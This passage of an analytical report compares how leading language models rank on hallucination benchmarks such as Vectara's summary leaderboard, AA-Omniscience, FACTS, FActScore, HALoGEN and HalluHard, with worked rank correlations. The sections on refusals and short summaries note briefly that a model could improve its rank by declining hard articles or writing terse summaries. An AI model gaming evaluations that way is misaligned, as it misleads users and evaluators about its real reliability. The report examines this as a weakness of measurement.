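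Among the invented models, a half-point penalty would put A (42.5 points) ahead of B (40). It would also have swapped two real models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of 24 April 2026, where Claude Opus 4.7 was second on net score with 26 points and GPT-5.5 was third with 20. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), an article on a Latvian news site, gives Claude Opus 4.7 a hallucination rate of 36%, which together with its net score implies an accuracy of about 46%. A score with a half-point penalty is the average of the accuracy and the net score, so GPT-5.5 would get about 38 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 36.

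The same calculation for 1 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.1 about 57 points and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56. Because the published figures are rounded, this one-point gap is effectively a tie. Under the official rule, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 8 points.

Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They think a somewhat arbitrary threshold is acceptable as long as the prompt states it. Stating the threshold makes the test fairer to the models, but a buyer still has to decide whether that threshold suits their own work.

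Artificial Analysis weights the results differently in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of language models. The index leaves out the net score and gives accuracy 10% of the total and "1 minus the hallucination rate" 5%. By that formula, B would still come first among the invented models, with 57% of the marks available for these two measures, but C (45%) would rank just above A (44%), even though A has the higher net score. A model that never answered a question would get a third of the marks.

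## Do the models that summarize most faithfully also lead on closed-book knowledge?

AA-Omniscience measures how well a model answers questions from memory and whether it declines to answer when it can't. A company that wants summaries of its own documents needs a different test, and may use the leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations.

In the FACTS suite, the grounded and closed-book rankings had a correlation of only 0.28. Google built both tests, but for several leading models the gap also appears when two unrelated organizations each build one. Some of the models that know the most have been mediocre at summarizing on Vectara's test, and a few small ones have been very good at it. The strength of the overall correlation is much less certain.

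### How Vectara scores a summary

The model receives an article and an instruction to summarize it concisely, using only the information in the passage. The summary may not exceed 20% of the article's length. If the text is unreadable or has too little content to summarize, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it cannot summarize the text.

The classifier HHEM then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, so

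hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries written.

If 750 of a model's 7,500 summaries score below the 0.5 threshold, its hallucination rate is 10%. Each summary gets one verdict, so a summary with one invented date counts the same as a summary with five if both score below the threshold.

The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and over about two years the best models bunched together at the top. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on ten subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. It classes 3,792 of them as low in complexity, such as a news article about living with panic attacks, and 3,939 as high, such as a chip manual explaining which pins determine how a device starts up. Hallucination rates were consistently higher on the complex articles and tended to rise with length.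 They were also higher overall than on the old set, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

Outsiders can't reproduce the results. The articles are private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The current classifier, HHEM-2.3, is closed-source, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's overview of the project. Anyone can download a related version, HHEM-2.1-Open, but it may give different scores. Vectara also has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination remains a problem, so the absolute rates should be treated with caution, but it has no obvious motive to favour one developer's models over another's.

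### Refusals and very short summaries

Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate. It also publishes an answer rate, the percentage of articles that the model summarized, because a model could improve its rank by refusing to summarize difficult articles.

The size of this effect depends on which articles a model refuses. Suppose a model would write an unsupported summary for 6% of the simple articles and 14% of the complex ones. If it summarizes everything, its hallucination rate is 10.1%. If it refuses a random quarter of the complex articles, its hallucination rate falls to 9.5% and its answer rate to 87%. Vectara's launch charts include only models with an answer rate of at least 95%, which would exclude this one. In theory, the model could meet that threshold and cut its hallucination rate to 5.4%, but only if every article it refused was one it would have gotten wrong. No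 current model is likely to predict its own mistakes that well.

Short summaries are harder to police. The prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum, and a short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. As a rough model, say that each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, and that one unsupported claim is enough to push the score below 0.5. The chance that a summary fails is then 1 − 0.99^m, where m is the number of claims:

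| Claims in the summary | Chance that the summary fails |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |

If two models are equally likely to get each claim wrong, one that writes five claims per article would have about a quarter of the hallucination rate of one that writes 20. A very short summary, such as "This article is about panic attacks", would be faithful but nearly useless.

Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for it. Its launch post gives no estimate of how closely the two are related. Because the FACTS grounding test also fails vague answers, a terse model could do well on Vectara's test and poorly on FACTS without making more false statements on either.

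### Who led in late 2025 and in May 2026

When the new article set launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came first with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Vectara reports that models from the Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM Granite 4 lines were not far behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B all had rates above 10%.

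CodingFleet, a software vendor, copied the scores of 11 newer models from the leaderboard in May 2026:

| Model | Developer | Vectara hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 8.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 10.4% |
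| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Alibaba | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 12.0% |

(CodingFleet prints the Qwen score under the name of the newer Qwen 3.6 Flash, but a footnote says that it belongs to 3.5.)

These 11 models are a selection from a leaderboard of more than 100, so their order is not their official rank. Apart from GPT-5.4 Mini, their rates are close together. With about 7,700 summaries, the choice of articles alone gives a 10% rate a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points either way. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is too large to be explained by that choice, but the four models from 10.4% to 10.8% are practically tied. CodingFleet labels GPT-5.5 "Good" at 9.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 "Borderline" at 9.8%, which exaggerates a half-point difference.

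### Four models on both leaderboards

Four of the 11 models can be matched with AA-Omniscience results from the months before May 2026, using the figures already discussed and Artificial Analysis' list of leaders from early 2026. The model version must be the same on both leaderboards, so a score for Claude Opus 4.6 can't be used for 4.7. All the AA-Omniscience scores must also come from the original question set, before version 1.1 made the test harder. Reasoning settings can't be matched as strictly, because Artificial Analysis often lists the same model separately for different amounts of reasoning, while CodingFleet's table gives only the model's name.

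Artificial Analysis' list gives Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus hallucination rates of 0%, but the zeros are probably missing values. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8 and no model had a hallucination rate below about 26%, which together imply that it answered at least 24% of the questions correctly. If it had given no wrong answers, its net score would equal its accuracy and it would have been second on the early-2026 list, where the second-place model scored 16, but it wasn't in the top three. Anyone who copied the zeros into a comparison would mistakenly put the two Claude models in first place.

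The table below shows the four matched models, with ranks in brackets (1 is best). Where a source gives only two of the three AA-Omniscience measures, the third comes from the formula that connects them.

| Model | Vectara hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% (1) | 57% (1) | 86% (4) | 20 (3) |
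| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% (2) | 16% (4) | 26% (1) | −6 (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% (3) | 55% (2) | 49% (3) | 33 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% (4) | 46% (3) | 36% (2) | 26 (2) |

The values below are Spearman's rho between the Vectara ranking and each of the others (n = 4). A positive value means models with fewer unsupported summaries also tend to do better on the AA-Omniscience measure.

| Vectara ranking compared with | rho | 95% interval |
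|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | −0.92 to 0.99 |
| Hallucination rate | −0.4 | −0.99 to 0.92 |
| Net score | −0.6 | −0.99 to 0.89 |

The intervals cover almost the whole scale, so we can infer almost nothing from these correlations about language models in general. If the four models were shuffled at random, rho would be at least 0.4 or at most −0.4 three times out of four. A reliable estimate needs many more models, and the two leaderboards probably have enough in common. Artificial Analysis had results for 86 models when it launched version 1.1.

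The same page reports that, across those 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. The correlation is high partly because the models range widely in ability, and very strong and very weak ones are easy to tell apart. But such close agreement means that if a larger sample showed a low correlation with Vectara, an unlucky choice of closed-book questions could hardly explain it.

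### The largest reversals

A model that ranks well on one leaderboard can still rank poorly on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, but the highest hallucination rate of the 11 models in CodingFleet's table. GPT-5.5 shows the reverse pattern if we compare the two leaderboards' published hallucination rates. Its rate was lower than Claude Opus 4.7's on Vectara's leaderboard (9.3% against 12.0%) but far higher on Artificial Analysis' (86% against 36%).

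The two rates have different denominators, but the ranking still reverses when closed-book errors are counted as a share of all questions. In 1,000 summaries, GPT-5.5 would write about 93 unsupported ones and Claude Opus 4.7 about 120. In 1,000 AA-Omniscience questions, GPT-5.5 would give about 370 wrong answers and Claude Opus 4.7 about 200. Someone who needs both kinds of work might care more about the much larger gap in closed-book errors, although most everyday questions are easier than those in AA-Omniscience.

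Anthropic's models had shown a similar contrast in November 2025. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. On Vectara's new set of articles, launched around the same time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's hallucination rate was at least three times the leader's. Being willing to say "I don't know" helps a model on AA-Omniscience, but it does little when the model has to summarize an article it has been given.

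Gemini 3 Pro had an even wider gap between knowledge and faithful summarizing. It led AA-Omniscience on accuracy in early 2026, with 56%, but was outside Vectara's top 25. It also came first on a second closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, with 76.4%, so the gap isn't specific to AA-Omniscience. Grok 4 and GPT-5, which ranked 3rd and 5th on FACTS Parametric, also had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara, well behind the leaders.

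Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro on Vectara's summarization test (10.4%, down from 13.6%), but it was no more accurate on AA-Omniscience's closed-book questions (55%, compared with 56%). It did give fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, down from about 40% of all questions to 22%. Google may have made the newer model more cautious in general, which would reduce both guesses and unsupported additions to a summary. One pair of models can't establish that, and the two improvements may have had separate causes.

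### Do small, fast models do better on Vectara?

Several of them do. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led the launch results, and GPT-5.4 Mini had by far the lowest hallucination rate in the May table, which also included the larger GPT-5.5. Among the three Claude models in that table, the rate rose with size, from 9.8% for Haiku to 10.6% for Sonnet and 12.0% for Opus.

Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2 are exceptions, as both are big models that were near the top at launch. Comparisons within a company also don't separate size from age, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is older than Sonnet 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7.

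Larger models have a clear advantage on closed-book tests, as Jackson and colleagues found for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok 4 led at launch partly because of its size, which Elon Musk has put at 3 trillion parameters. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less than a third as accurate as GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet its Vectara hallucination rate was about the same as theirs.

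The FACTS scores allow a cleaner comparison, because they include four pairs from the same company and roughly the same generation:

| Larger and smaller model | Smaller model's deficit on Parametric | Smaller model's deficit on Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 39.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 42.8 points | 11.6 points |
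| o3 and o4-mini | 36.6 points | 6.9 points |

In every pair, the smaller model did worse on both tests, but its deficit was at least three times as large when it had to answer from memory. Supplying the document removes most of the small models' disadvantage, but they still trail the large ones, whereas they seem to have an advantage on Vectara's leaderboard. Small models may write shorter or simpler summaries, which could explain the difference because FACTS penalizes vague answers and Vectara doesn't. The amount of reasoning could also explain it, because companies often sell their small models for quick replies and Vectara describes several of the large models with high hallucination rates as "thinking" models.

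### A check on 17 more results

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) tested 37 models in 2025 and scored each one separately for factual and faithful hallucination, with higher scores being better. These results don't come from Vectara or Artificial Analysis, so they can't replace a larger comparison of the two leaderboards, but they can show whether the general pattern holds when one team scores both abilities.

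For the top 17 entries in HKU's table, Spearman's rho between the factual and faithful scores is 0.22 (95% interval −0.30 to 0.64), close to the 0.28 between FACTS Grounding and Parametric. Grok 4 illustrates the weak correlation, ranking third on the factual score but tying for 12th on the faithful one. The HKU and FACTS correlations were calculated for this report from published scores, with tied ranks averaged.

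The correlation among all 37 models is probably higher than among these 17, because the weakest models are missing, as they are from the FACTS results. HKU orders its table by a final score that averages the two results, so a model that did badly on both won't be in the top 17, but one that did badly on only one may be.

The faithful scores are also coarse. All 17 are multiples of four, as they would be on a test with 25 equally weighted items. If HKU scored it that way, one item separates 96 from 100, and a second set of items could change much of the order.

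HKU tested some models in two modes, which gives a rough idea of how much the reasoning setting matters:

| Model | Factual score, standard / thinking | Faithful score, standard / thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 64 / 73 | 96 / 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 57 / 60 | 88 / 84 |

In both cases the thinking mode had the higher factual score and the lower faithful one. GPT-5 also had a higher factual score in its thinking mode than in its automatic one (72 against 68), but its faithful score was the maximum of 100 in both. A four-point fall in the faithful score may come from a single item, so it is weak evidence of a loss of faithfulness. The nine-point rise in Claude 4 Opus's factual score is more substantial, and it moved the model from fifth place to first for factual accuracy. Comparing the thinking version of a model on one leaderboard with the standard version on another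 could therefore create a reversal that isn't present in the model itself.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, have a large effect on the result. Without them, rho rises to 0.53 for the other 15 entries. Both had high faithful scores at HKU (100 and 96) and low factual ones (49 and 44). The FACTS results for o3 show the opposite pattern.

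## Do the rankings hold for long biographies and for citations?

Two studies of older models suggest that rankings from short answers or summaries hold moderately well for long articles. Rankings hold poorly for references, and web search reversed the order of two leading models from late 2025. A short question tests one fact, while a biography can contain 40, and the model decides which ones to include. If the user also wants references, the model can get the source wrong as well as the fact.

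### How FActScore grades a biography

The usual way of grading long texts dates from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave each model a person's name and asked for a biography. A language model then split the text into atomic facts, and a checker compared each fact with Wikipedia. The score for one biography is

FActScore = supported facts / all facts,

and a model's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. The splitting matters because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would have hidden much of the difference between models.

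Human annotators did the first round of checking, at about $4 per biography. They found 42.5% of facts supported for InstructGPT (an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT), 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so the choice of names strongly affects the score.

Min and colleagues then automated the checking, and their best versions produced scores within two percentage points of the human ones. But the judge model needs access to Wikipedia. When ChatGPT judged the facts from memory, it ranked PerplexityAI last of the three instead of first.

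The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself, and that all facts matter equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Because facts count equally, giving a queen the wrong father lowers the score by the same amount as misdating one of her portraits. A true fact that Wikipedia leaves out usually counts as an error.

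### Ten safe facts or forty riskier ones

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are right, and gives no credit for including more facts. Suppose one model writes a biography of a physicist with ten safe facts, such as her nationality and profession, and gets them all right. Another writes 40 facts and gets 34 right. The short biography scores 100% and the long one 85%, although the long one has more than three times as many correct facts.

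Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their results illustrate it. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models, both scored around 40%. Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46, so a reader got roughly 7 correct facts and 10 wrong ones from Alpaca, and 18 correct and 27 wrong from Vicuna. Whether Vicuna's version is better depends on whether the reader will check it.

LongFact, a 2024 test of long answers on many topics, came with a measure that adds credit for coverage. It sets a number K of correct facts that a reader would want. If S is the number of supported facts, then

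precision = S / all facts

recall@K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K).

The table shows the results for the two biographies, with K set to 32, and for a third in which half the facts are wrong.

| Biography | Facts | Supported | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 10 | 10 | 100% | 31% | 48% |
| Long | 40 | 34 | 85% | 100% | 92% |
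| Very long, half wrong | 80 | 40 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The long biography now beats the short one, as most readers would want, but so does the one with 40 false statements, which few would. The ranking also depends on K, and the short biography comes first when K is 11 or below. F1@K therefore includes a judgement about how much to reward detail, just as a net score includes one about how much to penalize a wrong answer.

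### Short answers, long articles and things that don't exist

Bang and colleagues gave three closed-book tasks to the same 13 models, all from the 2024 generation. The short task had 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia. The long task had 250 questions that needed at least a paragraph to answer, such as what Cyclone Bejisa did to Réunion. A judge model extracted the claims from the answers and checked them against Wikipedia.

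In the third task, the models were asked to describe things that don't exist. Some were species or medicines with names spliced together from real ones, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. Others were made-up businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. A model failed if it wrote as though the thing were real.

The table gives results in percent, with ranks in brackets (1 is best, based on unrounded figures). "Wrong when answered" leaves out questions the model declined.

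| Model | Short: correct | Short: wrong when answered | Long: precision | Long: F1@32 | Invented: accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6 (1) | 45.2 (3) | 71.0 (1) | 75.8 (1) | 42.3 (10) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8 (2) | 50.2 (5) | 52.4 (7) | 60.0 (4) | 40.8 (8) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6 (3) | 26.8 (1) | 56.9 (4) | 62.0 (2) | 6.9 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1 (4) | 37.3 (2) | 53.7 (5) | 56.2 (8) | 24.0 (3) |
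| Gemma 2 27B | 25.6 (5) | 68.3 (8) | 51.6 (8) | 56.7 (7) | 41.0 (9) |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2 (6) | 75.5 (9) | 38.1 (13) | 47.8 (12) | 83.5 (12) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.0 (7) | 56.2 (7) | 57.0 (3) | 58.5 (6) | 36.9 (5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.5 (8) | 76.0 (10) | 48.6 (9) | 52.2 (10) | 40.1 (7) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18.4 (9) | 78.1 (11) | 52.8 (6) | 60.1 (3) | 29.6 (4) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.7 (10) | 51.3 (6) | 65.2 (2) | 58.5 (5) | 39.8 (6) |
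| Mistral 7B | 17.3 (11) | 81.2 (12) | 39.5 (12) | 46.1 (13) | 86.4 (13) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.7 (12) | 85.2 (13) | 44.5 (11) | 53.3 (9) | 49.4 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 (13) | 48.4 (4) | 45.4 (10) | 51.0 (11) | 13.2 (2) |

Within the long task, a model's rank can depend heavily on the measure. Claude 3 Haiku ranked second on precision but 12th on recall, which put it fifth on F1@32. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between precision and recall is only 0.30.

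The next table uses Spearman's rho to compare how the tasks rank the models, with 95% intervals in brackets. One column ranks the models only by their errors, using the wrong-when-answered rate for the short task and precision for the long one. The other uses measures that also reward correct content, which are correct answers for the short task and F1@32 for the long one. The invented task has only one measure, so both columns use it. The rho values are new calculations from the published scores.

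| Pair of tasks | Ranked by errors only | Ranked with credit for content |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long | 0.62 (0.04 to 0.88) | 0.60 (0.03 to 0.88) |
| Short and invented | 0.62 (0.04 to 0.88) | 0.05 (−0.52 to 0.58) |
| Long and invented | 0.48 (−0.13 to 0.83) | 0.38 (−0.23 to 0.78) |

The rankings for short and long answers agree moderately well whichever measure is used. With credit for content in the long articles, 56 of the 78 pairs of models came out in the same order for both lengths. Two versions of the same test, using different kinds of invented names, agreed only a little better. Bang and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.59 between the spliced names and the made-up businesses, events and products, which means that 62 of the 78 pairs came out in the same order.

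Differences in topic may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The short questions came from Wikipedia pages at every level of prominence, while the long ones came only from the more prominent half.

How well a model does on the invented-names task has almost no relation to how many short questions it answers correctly. GPT-4o answered the most correctly but ranked tenth on invented names, while Llama 3.1 8B answered the fewest correctly and ranked second. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 83% of the short questions, and GPT-4o declined 4%. Across all 13 models, the ranking by how often they declined real short questions has a correlation of 0.82 (0.42 to 0.96) with the ranking on invented names. The task seems largely to reward caution, but caution isn't the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 405B came first without declining most often.

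Llama models did all the judging, which could have helped the Llama models under test. Three of these took the top three places on invented names. But human raters agreed with the judge on about 95% of the invented-name verdicts, and Llama 3.3 70B came only eighth, so bias towards Llama models is unlikely to explain much.

### Do good summarizers write accurate biographies and real references?

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 older models, from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, on nine tasks. The four directly relevant here are summarizing news articles, rewriting difficult passages in simpler language, writing biographies (graded with FActScore), and supplying academic references. For each task, the hallucination rate is the share of atomic facts, or of paper titles in the references task, that are unsupported, averaged over the responses the model gave.

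Ranking the models by these rates gives the following correlations (again new calculations):

| Pair of tasks | rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification and biographies | 0.93 | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| Summaries and simplification | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Summaries and biographies | 0.79 | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Biographies and references | 0.38 | −0.21 to 0.77 |
| Simplification and references | 0.22 | −0.36 to 0.68 |
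| Summaries and references | 0.20 | −0.37 to 0.67 |

The 0.79 correlation between summaries and biographies is surprising, given the 0.28 correlation between the grounded and closed-book FACTS tests. Summarizing a supplied article should differ from writing a biography from memory in much the same way as those two tests differ.

The correlation is higher partly because of the choice of models. FACTS compared leading commercial products, while *HALoGEN* included models as weak as Alpaca 7B, whose summaries had 70% unsupported facts. Weak models tend to do badly at every task, which raises the correlation. Without the four models that had more than 10% unsupported facts in their summaries, the correlation falls to 0.68, so this isn't the only reason. The remaining ten models are hard to separate as summarizers because their rates are all between 2% and 9%. The judge also disagreed with human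 annotators on 9 of 100 facts.

Refusals can change a model's rank here too. Llama 2 70B had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate on biographies but declined to write 35% of them. On *HALoGEN*'s utility score, which gives no credit for a biography a model refuses to write, it ranked tenth.

References are the clear exception. Llama 2 70B, fourth on biographies, was 13th of 14 on references because 77% of the titles it gave could not be found in the catalogue. RedPajama 7B was last on biographies but fourth on references. GPT-4 had 33% of its titles missing. The other 13 models had between 56% and 78% missing, so their ranking reflects fairly small differences among models that were all bad at this task.

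The task was also unusual because every prompt asked for references to support a false or misleading claim, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. The best response was to refuse, and *HALoGEN*'s utility score for this task counts only refusals. Alpaca 7B ranked first on that score because it gave references for only 3% of the prompts, but 72% of the titles it did give were fabricated. The refusal and fabrication rankings have a correlation of only 0.37, although both come from the same responses.

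### Fabricated sources and misused ones

*HALoGEN* looks up each reference's title in Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of academic papers, and passes the reference if the paper exists. But a real paper cited as support for a false claim will rarely support it, and Ravichander and colleagues leave that error to future work.

Detecting a misused source requires reading it, not just checking that it exists. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real and the citation details are correct, but the paper stresses that the reference answers should not change over time.

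Misused sources may be more harmful than invented ones, because a reader who looks up the title will find it and may not check further. A citation is also weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In Min and colleagues' 2023 data, PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

*HalluHard* measures both errors. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming.

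They randomly selected up to five claims from each answer. A judge based on GPT-5-mini searched for the cited source, read the text (including PDFs), and checked whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. Under the published grading instructions for legal questions, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail the reference.

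Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that don't exist, and one error fails the whole answer. The overall *HalluHard* score is a simple average of the four subjects, so it mixes a share of claims with a share of answers.

### Web search reversed the order of two leading models

Web search reversed the order of the only two models tested both with and without it. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it, while GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%. (The introduction to *HalluHard* gives both models a rate of roughly 30% with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2.)

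The reversal occurs in every subject:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | Opus 4.5, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 44.8% | 35.6% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 84.0% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 85.6% | 48.8% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 25.7% | 15.8% | 29.0% |

In programming, Opus 4.5 leads without search and GPT-5.2 leads with it, the opposite of the other three areas. The 2.6-point gap in law with search could easily be chance, since each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims. The gaps in research and medicine are far too large to be chance.

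Fan and colleagues report the two citation errors separately for the research questions. A claim fails if either check fails, so subtracting the reference failures from the total failures leaves the claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it. This subtraction isn't in *HalluHard*, and it assumes that the percentages are based on the same claims.

| Model, research questions | Source missing or miscited | Real source, claim unsupported | Total |
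|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search nearly eliminated fabricated and miscited sources for both models. But GPT-5.2 misused real sources about as often as before, while Opus 4.5 did so half as often. With search, the two models would score almost the same (6.4% and 7.0%) on a leaderboard that only checked whether references exist, but Opus 4.5 would be far ahead on one that also checked how the models used the sources.

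Opus 4.5 may owe part of this lead to the sources it chose. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so GPT-5.2 may have written about papers it had seen only in part. An encyclopedia article that supports the claim is the better citation for a student who wants reliable facts, but a scientist might prefer the original study.

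The search tools differ as well. FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine, whereas *HalluHard* uses each company's own tool with its default settings. *HalluHard* therefore compares each model together with its search tool. This is useful to someone choosing a product to buy, but it can't establish which model is better at reading what it finds.

Two models are too few for a meaningful rank correlation between the results with and without search. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. On about 120 claims, the judge's verdict on whether the source supported the claim matched the human consensus 87.9% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors at that rate could change a close ranking but are unlikely to explain the gap of almost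 24 points between the rates at which the two models misused real sources.

### Agreement across subjects, disagreement with other leaderboards

*HalluHard* has results without search for 15 entries, some of them the same model with and without thinking. The correlation between the rankings for law and research, where the task is the same, is 0.95 (0.81 to 0.99). Between research and programming, where the definition of an error changes, it is 0.79 (0.40 to 0.94). The entries range from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2, which makes high correlations more likely, and related entries make both intervals too narrow. Even so, changing the subject seems to affect the rankings much less than changing what the model has to do.

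Some models placed very differently on the other leaderboards. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience when that test launched, but came 13th of 15 on *HalluHard*, with a rate of 79.5%. Gemini 3 Pro came fourth on *HalluHard*, despite a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience and a place outside the top 25 on Vectara's summaries. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the largest model did best on *HalluHard* and the smallest did worst. The three Claude models in Vectara's May 2026 figures, which included newer versions, ranked in the reverse order.

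Haiku's fall is easier to understand from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, and found that models declined to answer much more often than they did in long conversations. A model that knows its limits can say "I don't know" to a single question and be done. Asked for several paragraphs with a citation after every claim, it apparently finds it harder to stop. ("Knows" is shorthand, of course. All that the test can observe is whether the model declines.)

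The experiment also suggests a weakness in tests with invented names. Models were more likely to decline questions about fabricated artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces of a real paper in the training data are enough to make a model guess. A model could therefore decline every question about made-up bookstores and still invent details about real ones.

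GPT-5 mini ranked very differently on the two kinds of citation error. It had the lowest share of fabricated references among the ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, where the source must also support the claim, 92.6% of its claims failed and it ranked 12th of 15. The comparison isn't fair, because the prompts differed and Fan and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning.

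Changing only a model's reasoning setting can change its rank. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2 with no reasoning had a rate of 46.4%, slightly worse than Opus 4.5, which stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 did much better than Opus 4.5, with rates of 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

### How much of this applies to current models?

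The evidence on biographies is limited. *FActScore*, *HALoGEN* and *HalluLens* tested models from 2022 to 2024, and their results may not hold for models people use in 2026. *HalluHard* is more recent, but it tested models from the second half of 2025 and didn't include biographies.

The older tests may also have become too easy for newer models. Fan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's figures, report that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact can be as low as about 1%, even without web access. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, GPT-5 in thinking mode had a rate of 87.3%, although both tests ask for long answers and check individual claims.

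LongFact and *HalluHard* probably differ mainly in what they require. LongFact covers well-documented topics and requires no citations, while *HalluHard* requires details from specialist sources and proof that the sources contain them. LongFact is closer to the needs of a reader who wants an overview of a famous person's life, and *HalluHard* is closer to those of a lawyer preparing a brief. If other leading models are also near 1% on LongFact, the differences between them are too small to rank them usefully.

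## What do studies that correlate many benchmarks find?

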